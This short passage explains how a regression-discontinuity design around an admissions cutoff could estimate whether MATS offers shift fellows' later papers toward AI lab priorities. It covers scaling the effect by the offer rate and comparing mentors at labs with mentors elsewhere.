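Suppose 10% of the people just above the cutoff received an offer and nobody below it did. If the share of later papers on lab priorities was 2 percentage points higher above the cutoff, an offer would have raised that share by about 20 points. MATS would need to combine several cohorts because so few applicants near the cutoff receive offers and many applicants never publish. It would also have to compare fellows who had lab mentors with those who had mentors elsewhere, because a mentor at a nonprofit may narrow a fellow's interests just as much.
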